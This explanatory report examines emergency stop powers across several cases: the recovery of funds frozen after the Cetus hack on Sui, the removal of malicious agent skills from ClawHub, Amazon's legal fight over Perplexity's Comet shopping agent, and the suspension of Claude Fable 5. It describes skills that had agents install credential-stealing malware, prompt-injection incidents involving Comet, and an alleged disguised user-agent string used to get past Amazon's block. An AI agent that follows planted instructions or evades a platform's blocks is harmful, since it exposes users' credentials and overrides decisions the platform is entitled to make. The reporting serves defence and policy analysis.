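On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker moved about $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the other $162 million by refusing transactions from the attacker's two addresses, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The validators needed no vote to freeze the money, but they could not move it, since that normally requires the owner's signature.

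Cetus asked for a vote on taking the money back, and Sui Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, set the terms. Validators had up to seven days to vote. Each validator's vote was weighted by its stake, meaning the tokens that it and its supporters had committed to the network. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of all stake to vote yes or no, and more stake voting yes than no. Token holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another one. The vote opened on 27 May and ended after the two-day minimum, with 90.9% in favour. Coinlive reports that 1.5% abstained and 7.2% did not vote, so very little stake voted against the proposal.

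The approved change let a specified address act as the attacker's two accounts, but only for one prepared transaction each. The money went to an account that required four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each. The Foundation planned to sign only if others could not, so a payment would normally need both keys from Cetus and both from OtterSec, and either could block it.

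The Foundation excluded its own stake from the vote to stay neutral, but it organised the vote, held two of the keys and was lending Cetus money to repay users. The voters also had an interest in the outcome, because full repayment would be better for the value of their tokens.

Elem and Talmon give the Sui vote a success rate of 73%, which is roughly the share of the stolen money that the freeze had already saved. The rest was long gone by the time voting began, five days after the theft. The vote gave victims a way to get the frozen money back and established that most of the network agreed. If the validators had waited for a vote before freezing anything, the attacker would probably have moved all of the money.

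This sort of recovery is controversial. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares it to the 2016 fork that reversed a theft on Ethereum and split its community. Some people kept the unaltered blockchain running as Ethereum Classic. A majority with the power to take back stolen money could also take money from someone whose trade was merely unpopular, so there is good reason to limit an upgrade to two named transactions.

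### Powers that expire

A permanent emergency power can attract people who want to misuse it. After the Balancer theft, Bankless asked what would stop regulators from forcing blockchains to freeze other users, now that several had shown they could. *Payload PR* raised a similar risk with its own four-year window, since someone could coerce Balancer's officials into pausing its pools and blocking any attempt to restart them.

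An expiry date limits that risk, but an attack could begin on the last day of the pause window, leaving almost no time to fix the flaw. Balancer therefore adds a buffer. A version 6 pool paused just before its window closes in February 2028 can stay paused for another 180 days, and then restarts permanently without anyone's approval. Whoever holds the pause power can reset the buffer by restarting the pool and immediately pausing it again, but only while the window is still open.

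Users also need a way to withdraw their funds if the people who control the pause act maliciously. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* acknowledges that in version 2, those people could lock up funds by pausing the exchange and leaving its emergency withdrawal mode off. This contradicts Balancer's earlier assurance that users could always withdraw. In version 3, anyone can turn on the withdrawal mode during a pause, which makes a malicious pause much less damaging.

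Lido, a service that stakes tokens for its users, has a panic button that works only once. A designated account can use it to pause important contracts instantly for a limited time, whereas a vote of token holders may take several days. The button expires if nobody uses it. These restrictions sharply limit abuse, but a false alarm uses up the protection until someone installs another button.

Elem and Talmon suggest that a pause power should expire only once a platform has met security milestones, such as a mathematical proof that its code is correct or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing serious. Balancer might well have passed such a test. Several independent firms had audited its second version, which had been running for more than four years when it was attacked. After StakeWise used its power to destroy and reissue tokens, its team started a vote on giving that power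 up.

The other suggestion, regular renewal, seems safer because nobody has to certify that the code has no serious flaws left. Token holders could renew the council's power each year for as long as users keep substantial sums in the contract. If the token holders forgot, the power would lapse as Balancer's did, so the platform should warn depositors early enough for them to withdraw before the deadline.

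## Removing malicious add-ons from an agent store

Pausing a smart contract stops it for everyone because all its users share one copy on the blockchain, whereas each user of an AI agent add-on installs a separate copy. ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons, called skills, for the open-source agent OpenClaw. A skill is a small package built around a file of plain-language instructions, and some include scripts. According to VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and send data over the internet. In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills that led to the theft of passwords and cryptocurrency.

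### Hundreds of skills from a few accounts

The security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the attackers disguised a skill as something useful, such as a video summariser or a crypto wallet tracker, and listed another program as a requirement in its instructions. That program was malware that collected saved passwords, login keys and wallet data. The user or the agent installed it, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, found a fake requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 cases.

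Counts of the malicious skills vary. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386, of which 354 came from one account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the security company Antiy, which had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February. Koi's count had risen to 824 by 16 February, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

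Duplicates probably explain some of the disagreement. One attacker published 28 versions of the same "auto-updater", each with a different ending to its name. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. It counts such copies separately and states that its total is incomplete.

A few accounts had published most of the malicious skills, so banning an account was much more efficient than removing skills one by one. But banned publishers could easily return, because ClawHub did not verify identities and let anyone publish from an account at least a week old.

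### Reports, removals and screening

The first malicious skills that OpenSourceMalware found date from 27 January, and a larger wave followed from 31 January to 2 February. Paul McCarty, who found them, published his report on 1 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. He contacted ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times by email and social media. Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users* reports that Steinberger said he was too busy to address the issue. Koi also sent ClawHub its full list of malicious skills.

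By 3 February, when McCarty last updated his report, three of the seven publisher accounts were gone from ClawHub, including the one with 354 skills. ClawHub therefore seems to have removed the worst offender within days of the main wave. That account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but the number of victims is unknown because attackers also inflated download counts. Most of the skills were still available in OpenClaw's public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

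Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. VirusTotal checks whether it already has a verdict on an identical package. If not, a language model examines the instructions and scripts. ClawHub automatically approves a skill rated benign, adds a warning to a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one. ClawHub repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet", because an attacker can mislead an agent with ordinary language, without any known malware.

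Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. Another security company had disclosed one of them in March, but it was still available in mid-May. It contained a file too large for many scanners to inspect. A skill called money-radar gave financial advice using affiliate links that it fetched from its publisher's server. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill, so a daily scan of the same files might find nothing new. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned their publishers' accounts. It added screening by NVIDIA in June.

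ClawHub's record over a longer period looks better. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 627 of the 66,157 skills collected on 20 April were malicious, and that only 23 of those were still identifiable on ClawHub on 15 July. About 96% had gone in 86 days. By comparison, *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 97.5% of all skills listed on 22 June were still there on 14 July. The periods differ, but ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The figures don't show how many people installed the malicious skills before they disappeared, or whether some returned under new names.

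### Copies that delisting does not reach

Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a copy of ClawHub's guide for its moderators, explains that revoking a version of a skill permanently removes that version from the registry and, if a safe version exists, makes it the latest. This protects people who install the skill afterward, but anyone who already has the bad version keeps it until they update or delete it.

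Many copies can remain after a store delists an add-on. Rotifer, which sells a competing scanner, reports that ClawHub delisted its most-downloaded skill after 311,000 downloads. If one in ten of those downloads led to a copy still in use, 31,100 copies would remain.

Deleting the skill itself may not be enough either. *MalSkillBench* describes one that altered how the agent starts up, so that every later session ran the attacker's code even if the user never opened the skill again. Unit 42 found that some of the early malware also survived the removal of the skill that had installed it. A full clean-up therefore involves several parties:

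| What is left | What delisting does | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The listing on ClawHub | Removes it | ClawHub |
| Copies in other repositories | Nothing | Whoever runs each repository |
| The installed skill | Nothing | The user, or a store that can disable it remotely |
| Malware that the skill installed | Nothing | The user, usually with security software |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Nothing | The user, or the service that issued them |

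Stores for conventional code also have trouble with leftover copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious packages for the Go programming language, which users often download through an intermediary that keeps its own copies. The intermediary had already copied at least 1,577 packages that later disappeared from GitHub, and such copies often remained available long afterwards.

Phone and browser makers can go further because they control the software that runs the add-on. In March 2011, Google removed dozens of malicious apps from its Android store and then deleted them remotely from people's phones. It also had to send a separate update to undo the malware's changes. Chrome disables installed extensions that Google has identified as malware. Mozilla maintains a blocklist that Firefox checks, and it distinguishes between soft and hard blocks, as ESMA does for trading software.

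OpenClaw could similarly check a blocklist at the start of each session. Because the program is open source and runs on the user's machine, a determined user could remove the check, but most victims would have no reason to. Koi offers a voluntary version, a skill called Clawdex that compares installed skills with Koi's database of malicious ones. Users who install it should check that it is genuine, since Koi also found fake security scanners on ClawHub.

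An add-on that runs on a server is easier to stop. Apps in ChatGPT, for example, depend on a connection between ChatGPT and the developer's server, so OpenAI can disable an app for everyone by refusing to connect. But this also makes a false alarm more disruptive, because disconnecting a hosted app interrupts all its users, perhaps halfway through a purchase, while existing users of a skill that ClawHub wrongly delists can keep using it.

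### Holds, warnings and appeals on ClawHub

ClawHub's current rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, allow moderators to act against malicious skills, misleading descriptions, suspicious installation instructions, impersonation and skills that ask for undeclared permissions. In serious cases, moderators can place a hold on a skill or its publisher. A hold can hide existing skills, and new ones may start out hidden until somebody reviews the case. The rules do not require notice before a hold, which is reasonable when a skill steals passwords.

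ClawHub gives publishers more warning before acting against their accounts. It checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers, and one who crosses a threshold can receive an automatic warning with a deadline. If the publisher is still over the threshold at the next check after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. It excludes less certain signals from this process. The warning gives an honest developer time to fix a mistake, but an attacker could use that time to publish more malware if ClawHub could not impose an immediate hold.

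A developer whose skill is blocked can download the scan results, correct the problem and upload a new version. Banned users can appeal through a form, but the rules set no deadline for deciding an appeal. Moderators can lift a hold once they confirm it was a false alarm. Copyright complaints follow a slower process, in which OpenClaw staff review each request by hand and may leave the skill in place.

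OpenClaw promises ClawHub users less. It says it will publicly disclose faults in the service when there is evidence of real harm or when users need to act, for instance by changing their passwords. This includes malicious content that reached users because the platform failed. A public notice is a weak substitute for contacting everyone who installed a skill, because many of them will never see the notice.

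### Reasons, notice and complaints under EU law

Two EU laws limit how a platform can suspend the people who publish on it. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell to consumers through an online marketplace. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers services that store content for their users, whether or not those users are businesses, so it is more relevant to hobbyists who give away skills on ClawHub.

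| | Platform-to-Business Regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The specific facts and the contract terms relied on, before or when a suspension takes effect | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision |
| Advance notice | 30 days before closing a whole account; none for suspending one product | None for removing content; a warning before suspending people who often post clearly illegal content |
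| Complaints | A free internal procedure, with access to mediators | A free internal procedure for six months, then a certified outside body |
| Main exceptions | A legal duty to act sooner, an overriding reason in national law, or repeated breaches | No reasons needed for deceptive mass commercial content |

Neither law prevents a store from removing malware immediately. Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, the store can suspend a single skill as long as it gives the publisher its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. To close the publisher's whole account after a first offence, the store has to give 30 days' notice unless another exception applies, because a first offence isn't a repeated breach. It can hide the malicious skill in the meantime. The exception for legal duties is meant for orders that leave no time for notice, as happened with the US order that took Anthropic's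 model Claude Fable 5 offline.

The Digital Services Act's exception for deceptive mass commercial content might cover the 28 near-identical auto-updaters, although they may not count as "commercial" because their purpose was theft. An honest developer whose one skill triggers a scanner would fall outside the exception and is entitled to reasons, and a larger platform cannot leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from the complaint procedures in both laws, but they must still give reasons.

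Another gap in the Platform-to-Business Regulation is that it covers only sales to consumers, while stores such as AWS Marketplace and Salesforce's AgentExchange sell mainly to companies. A developer there would often have to rely on the contract and the Digital Services Act. The Regulation also wouldn't help Perplexity, whose shopping agent Amazon tried to block, because that agent buys goods on Amazon rather than selling them.

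The Regulation may also be repealed soon. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* confirms that a pending package of changes to EU digital law would repeal it. BILL, a legislation tracker, shows that the EU institutions were still negotiating the proposal on 7 October 2026, so the Regulation was still in force then. Some of its provisions would stay temporarily because other laws refer to them. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, uses the Regulation's definitions.

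According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the official rationale is that the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act have superseded the Regulation. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* likewise describes the package as consolidation rather than a withdrawal of protections. That description seems too generous in one respect, because the Digital Services Act has no general equivalent of the Regulation's 30-day notice before a platform closes a business's account.

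### The honest developer

It is hard to remove malware quickly without sometimes removing harmless skills. Even OpenSourceMalware's list seems to include a harmless skill. Its total of 386 includes two skills from an account called danman60, but the list names only two skills from that account and marks one of them as not currently malicious.

Automatic scanners make many more doubtful calls. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners that ClawHub uses and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. The researchers also had people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Depending on the scanner, the reviewers agreed with 51% to 75% of its flags, and it caught 22% to 61% of the skills they flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that warranted a closer look, which is a much lower bar than malware. The exact rates may not hold for the whole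 registry, because the sample came from a small pool of skills whose files had not changed since March.

The rarity of malware makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

Malicious skills flagged = 100 × 0.60 = 60

Harmless skills flagged = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

If the store blocked every flagged skill, about nine in ten of the blocked skills would be harmless, and 40 malicious ones would remain. ClawHub blocks only skills rated malicious, which spares most of the harmless ones. VirusTotal gave that rating to 210 skills in Xiong and Zhang's data and rated another 4,643 suspicious. A warning still drives away some of an honest developer's users, but far fewer than a block would.

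User reports can also be wrong or dishonest. By default, ClawHub has automatically hidden a skill once more than three people report it, so four accounts working together could get a competitor's skill hidden. The store can ban people for false reports, but by then the competitor has lost downloads.

A short hold on new downloads seems justified even on fairly weak evidence. Suppose a developer sells 40 copies of a skill a day for $5 each. A mistaken one-day hold costs the developer at most $200 in sales, and some customers will come back. If the skill is a password stealer, leaving it up for that day exposes 40 more people, any of whom could lose much more than $200. A hold lasting months is harder to justify, because the developer keeps losing sales after the store has had time to review the skill.

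Disabling installed copies should require stronger evidence, such as a person confirming that the skill contains malware. People may depend on the skill for their work, and stopping it suddenly can leave their agents with half-finished tasks. If a skill is only suspicious, the store could notify the people who use it and let them decide whether to keep using it, as Mozilla does with soft blocks.

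Human reviewers cannot check every skill, but they could start with the most downloaded. The top 10% of ClawHub's skills, about 6,500, account for 47% of downloads. Attackers can inflate download counts, but that would also move their skills up the review queue. Reviewers should also prioritize skills already on hold, and ClawHub could commit to deciding those cases within a day or two.

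## Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity's shopping agent

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon could not delist Comet the way ClawHub can delist a skill, because Amazon did not host it. To keep the assistant out, Amazon had to either recognise it among ordinary customers or get Perplexity to stop it. Amazon tried both, and the dispute led to what The Indian Express describes as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

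### A block that lasted a day

Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, traces the dispute to November 2024 in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). At the time, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature was ordering goods from Amazon through a few accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make it hard for customers to return their purchases. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

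Comet, released in 2025, used the customer's own account instead. Amazon noticed it in early August and complained to Perplexity's chief business officer, who denied that Comet was "agentic", according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 19 August Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon says that Perplexity bypassed it with an update within 24 hours.

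In the appeals court's later opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) notes that the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the assistant's user-agent string after the block. This string is a label that software sends to a website with each request. Amazon alleges that Comet's label presented it as Google Chrome.

To work, Amazon's barrier had to recognise every Comet session, and one software update apparently defeated it. Perplexity could have blocked the assistant from Amazon much more reliably, because the assistant cannot navigate a page without instructions from Perplexity's servers. A court order against Perplexity was therefore more useful to Amazon than another barrier. Amazon sued in November 2025, after two more complaints in September and a formal demand on 31 October.

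### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted it on 9 March 2026, after indicating that it was a close call. She did not require Amazon to post a bond, money set aside to compensate Perplexity if the order turns out to be wrong.

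Perplexity appealed the next day. The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) points out that the injunction never came into force. Without the hold, the injunction would have kept Comet's assistant off Amazon for 140 days before the appeals court found that Amazon was not entitled to it, and Perplexity would have had no bond to claim against.

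The judges struggled to find a suitable comparison at the June hearing. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court vacated the injunction. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September.

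### Who accessed Amazon's computers

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Chesney had included in those losses the hours that Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet. The appeals court did not decide whether those hours counted, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

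Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises it as a ruling that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with it, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter then counts as unauthorised access. The situation seems very similar to Comet's, but Smith observed that the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and analysed whether that access was authorised.

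To decide who accessed Amazon, Smith looked at how Comet works. He relied partly on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and several allies including Mozilla. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to find running shoes:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
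3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers directly. The assistant could not have broken the law either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and Smith held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. Smith concluded that the user was using that tool, so Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers through it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that alone did not amount to entry.

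That last step is the weakest part of the opinion. The customer asks only for running shoes, and Perplexity's servers determine how to get them. Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore responsible for what the assistant did on its own. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, but Safari does not choose what to buy. Smith accepted that Perplexity might, on different facts, control the assistant closely enough to gain entry, but did not explain how much control that would take. In comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman expects this undefined threshold to produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

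Smith's argument from the rule of lenity was stronger. Under that rule, courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, even though companies can also sue under it. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA by accessing Amazon, customers who sent the assistant there might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way.

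Smith dealt with the California law more briefly. It defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, which Perplexity's instructions arguably do. He answered that it still matters under the law who caused the access, and that the user did. But a user and a company can both cause the same access, so his answer seems weak.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its witnesses said that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which Smith considered too abstract. He added that customers might blame the assistant for a poor choice, since they had decided to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity claimed that the expert could not fully reproduce the problems and that the company had since fixed them.

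### iPhones, employees and the claims that remain

The ruling covers only one product's access under two anti-hacking laws, based on the evidence available before a trial. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including torts (civil wrongs such as trespass), and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

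Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that the CFAA might apply differently to an agent whose developer's servers contact the shop directly. Amazon has gone back to the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that an amended complaint in September accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

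At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had cut part of the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August reasoning would not protect that version if it contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers. Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that a claim is legally plausible, so Amazon still has to prove its allegations.

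The August ruling gives developers a reason to run their agents through the customer's own device, because running them on the developer's servers carries more legal risk. This may make the agents harder to stop, since their requests come from the same computer and browser as the customer's and are harder for a shop to tell apart. Agents that run on a developer's servers are easier to recognise and block.

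### Blocks, terms of service and the customer's account

The ruling does not require Amazon to give Comet access. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to improve their bot detection and login checks, and to limit how quickly one account can make transactions. Retailers can do this without a court order, but the measures may not work for long, as Amazon found in August 2025. They also risk false alarms, since a customer who shops quickly can look like a program.

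Agents that identify themselves are much easier to block. Websites publish a file called robots.txt that names automated visitors and lists the pages each should avoid. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found that Amazon's file listed 99 agents that should stay off the entire site, including Perplexity's web crawler. Amazon could not list Meta's assistant Muse because Meta had published no name for it. Muse uses an ordinary browser, and Meta told users that Muse's browsing would appear as their own activity. Named agents can also ignore robots.txt, because it has no means of enforcement.

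When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, it told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Those terms bind customers, but Amazon's complaints were about Meta, which isn't a party to them. Perplexity is in a similar position when it acts through customers' accounts, although it may have been bound by Amazon's terms through the accounts it managed in 2024.

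Contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. The recruitment-data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, but a district court then found that its scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the case ended with hiQ accepting liability for $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that the Ninth Circuit did not rule out, such as interference with Amazon's business relationships and violation of the copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

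Amazon could also suspend the customer's account, since the customer agreed to the terms. This would stop any agent that needs to log in to the account, even if Amazon couldn't detect the agent's next version. But it would also cut the customer off from their order history, returns and subscriptions for using a prohibited browser. Goldman worries that if websites rely more heavily on contract terms to keep software out, ordinary people could incur serious legal liability by accident, because few check whether they have permission to visit a site.

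### Amazon's case against undisclosed agents

Amazon's strongest argument is about security. An agent logged in to a customer's account can see past orders and spend money, and it is vulnerable to prompt injection. Kaba cites reports from 2025 that a single click could make Comet steal data, and that Comet had followed a phishing email to a malicious website and asked the user for their bank login. If Amazon learned of an attack on Comet, it would want to stop every Comet session at once without affecting other customers, but it could not do this if Comet looked like Chrome.

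Automated visits can also distort the figures that advertisers rely on. If an agent looks like a person, an advertiser may pay for an ad that no person saw. Amazon says it has also spent money tracing Comet and rebuilding its own barriers.

In the Muse dispute, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argued that services that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon says it follows this rule itself. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon's Buy for Me tool, which shops on other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

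The comparison with restaurants is imperfect because a delivery app lists a restaurant's menu and takes orders under its own brand, while Comet operates the customer's existing account. A closer comparison might be a customer who sends an assistant to the shop with a list.

### Perplexity's case for the customer's choice

Perplexity's argument is that customers may already search Amazon, compare products and pay, and want software to do the same things for them. When Amazon sued, Perplexity said that customers' login details stayed on their own devices (Insurance Journal, 2025). It accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so blocking Comet protects Rufus from a competitor.

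According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union feared that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research. A reporter who uses software to check what a platform shows its users could be in Perplexity's position, with the platform deciding whether the reporter had committed a crime.

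Perplexity's case is weakest where it allegedly disguised its agent, because a customer's right to choose a tool does not obviously include a right to hide that tool from the shop. Perplexity's own users also dispute its assurances about privacy. *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) describes a proposed class action, filed in late November 2026, which alleges that Comet sent users' browsing histories to Perplexity's servers even after they had opted out. No court has tested the allegation yet, but if it is true, Amazon's warnings about customer data were justified.

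Perplexity has an understandable reason for not identifying the assistant. As Smith notes, the label Amazon wanted would have let Amazon block the assistant. An honest label helps a shop stop a hijacked agent, but also exclude a competitor. Few developers will volunteer the label without some assurance about how shops will use it.

### When a ban protects users

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes giving developers that assurance on certain conditions. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to let software do what they may already do by hand. The user can withdraw permission at any time, remains the account holder, and cannot give the agent more powers than the account has.

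An economic model compares three rules for when Amazon can refuse a shopping agent. Under platform control, Amazon can refuse any agent. Under user control, customers can use any agent. Under certified delegation, Amazon must admit any agent verified to meet a standard for security and accountability, but may refuse others.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a shopping agent is worth $10 million, and its developer must spend $4 million adapting it to Amazon before the parties bargain over the gains. Zhang and Xu divide gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution. If Amazon has a veto, the agent needs Amazon, the developer and customers, so each gets a third, or about $3.3 million. The developer would lose money, so it would not build the agent. If customers have a right to use the agent, Amazon's consent is unnecessary,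 so the developer gets $5 million and builds it.

Suppose the agent would also cause $7 million of fraud and privacy losses to other people. Under user control, the developer still builds it, although its total cost is $11 million and it is worth only $10 million. Another $0.5 million of security work would cut the losses to $1 million, but the developer has no reason to pay for it because the losses fall on others. Under certified delegation, the developer must do the security work to get access. It spends $4.5 million and receives $5 million, and the overall gain is $4.5 million.

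By this reasoning, a ban mainly protects users when the harm falls on people who did not choose the agent and no milder measure would prevent it. It mainly protects the platform when a milder measure would do and the platform still refuses. Amazon's stated reasons look quite different under this test:

| Reason for a ban | Milder measure | Who gains most from a ban if that measure is in place |
|---|---|---|
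| Attackers may hijack the agent | Security tests, separate credentials, approval of each purchase | Customers, if the tests show serious flaws |
| Amazon cannot recognise the agent | Required identification | Amazon |
| Advertisers pay for views that no person had | Leaving identified agents out of the count | Amazon, which keeps its advertising revenue |
| The agent may choose a worse offer | A warning to the customer | Amazon, since the customer can change tools |

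Zhang and Xu would not protect Comet as Amazon describes it, because they exclude agents that bypass security systems or override access controls. This is harsh if an agent bypasses only an unjustified ban. Under certification, though, a safe agent could gain access legitimately and would not need to hide its identity.

Under the proposal, a slow or expensive certifier would keep out small developers, and a lax one would let in agents that can be hijacked. Zhang and Xu's simulations use illustrative values rather than data from real disputes, so they can't show whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks at Amazon.

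### Doubao in China and eBay's approval rule

The case for a ban is stronger in messaging than in shopping. In December 2025, Chinese apps blocked the Doubao phone assistant, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Zhang and Xu contrast Doubao's dispute with the messaging service WeChat with Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. An assistant that reads a user's messages also reads what the user's friends wrote, without their consent, and the friends may not know whether a reply came from a person. Neither the user's permission nor a label identifying the assistant only to WeChat can resolve these concerns. The same concerns would not justify a similar block by an app that shows users only their own data.

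eBay banned buying agents that it has not approved in 2026. Amazon's terms do not require approval in advance, though Amazon can still refuse any agent. eBay has a reason of its own for caution, because a mistaken bid in an auction affects the other bidders and a seller who may have only one of the item. That reason is much weaker for goods at a fixed price. Approval by eBay also differs from Zhang and Xu's certification, because eBay makes the decision itself and could turn down a safe agent that competes with its own services.

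## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

An agent that loses its model stops working in every marketplace at once, while an agent that Amazon or eBay blocks can still shop elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest model, Claude Fable 5, after an order from the US government. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them among its users, so everyone lost access for almost three weeks.

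### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, was meant for long, multi-step agent tasks. Customers could use it the same day through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks.

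At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order that restricts who may receive a technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and a second model. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez attributes the directive to the Commerce Department, which has neither published it nor stated its legal basis. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models running.

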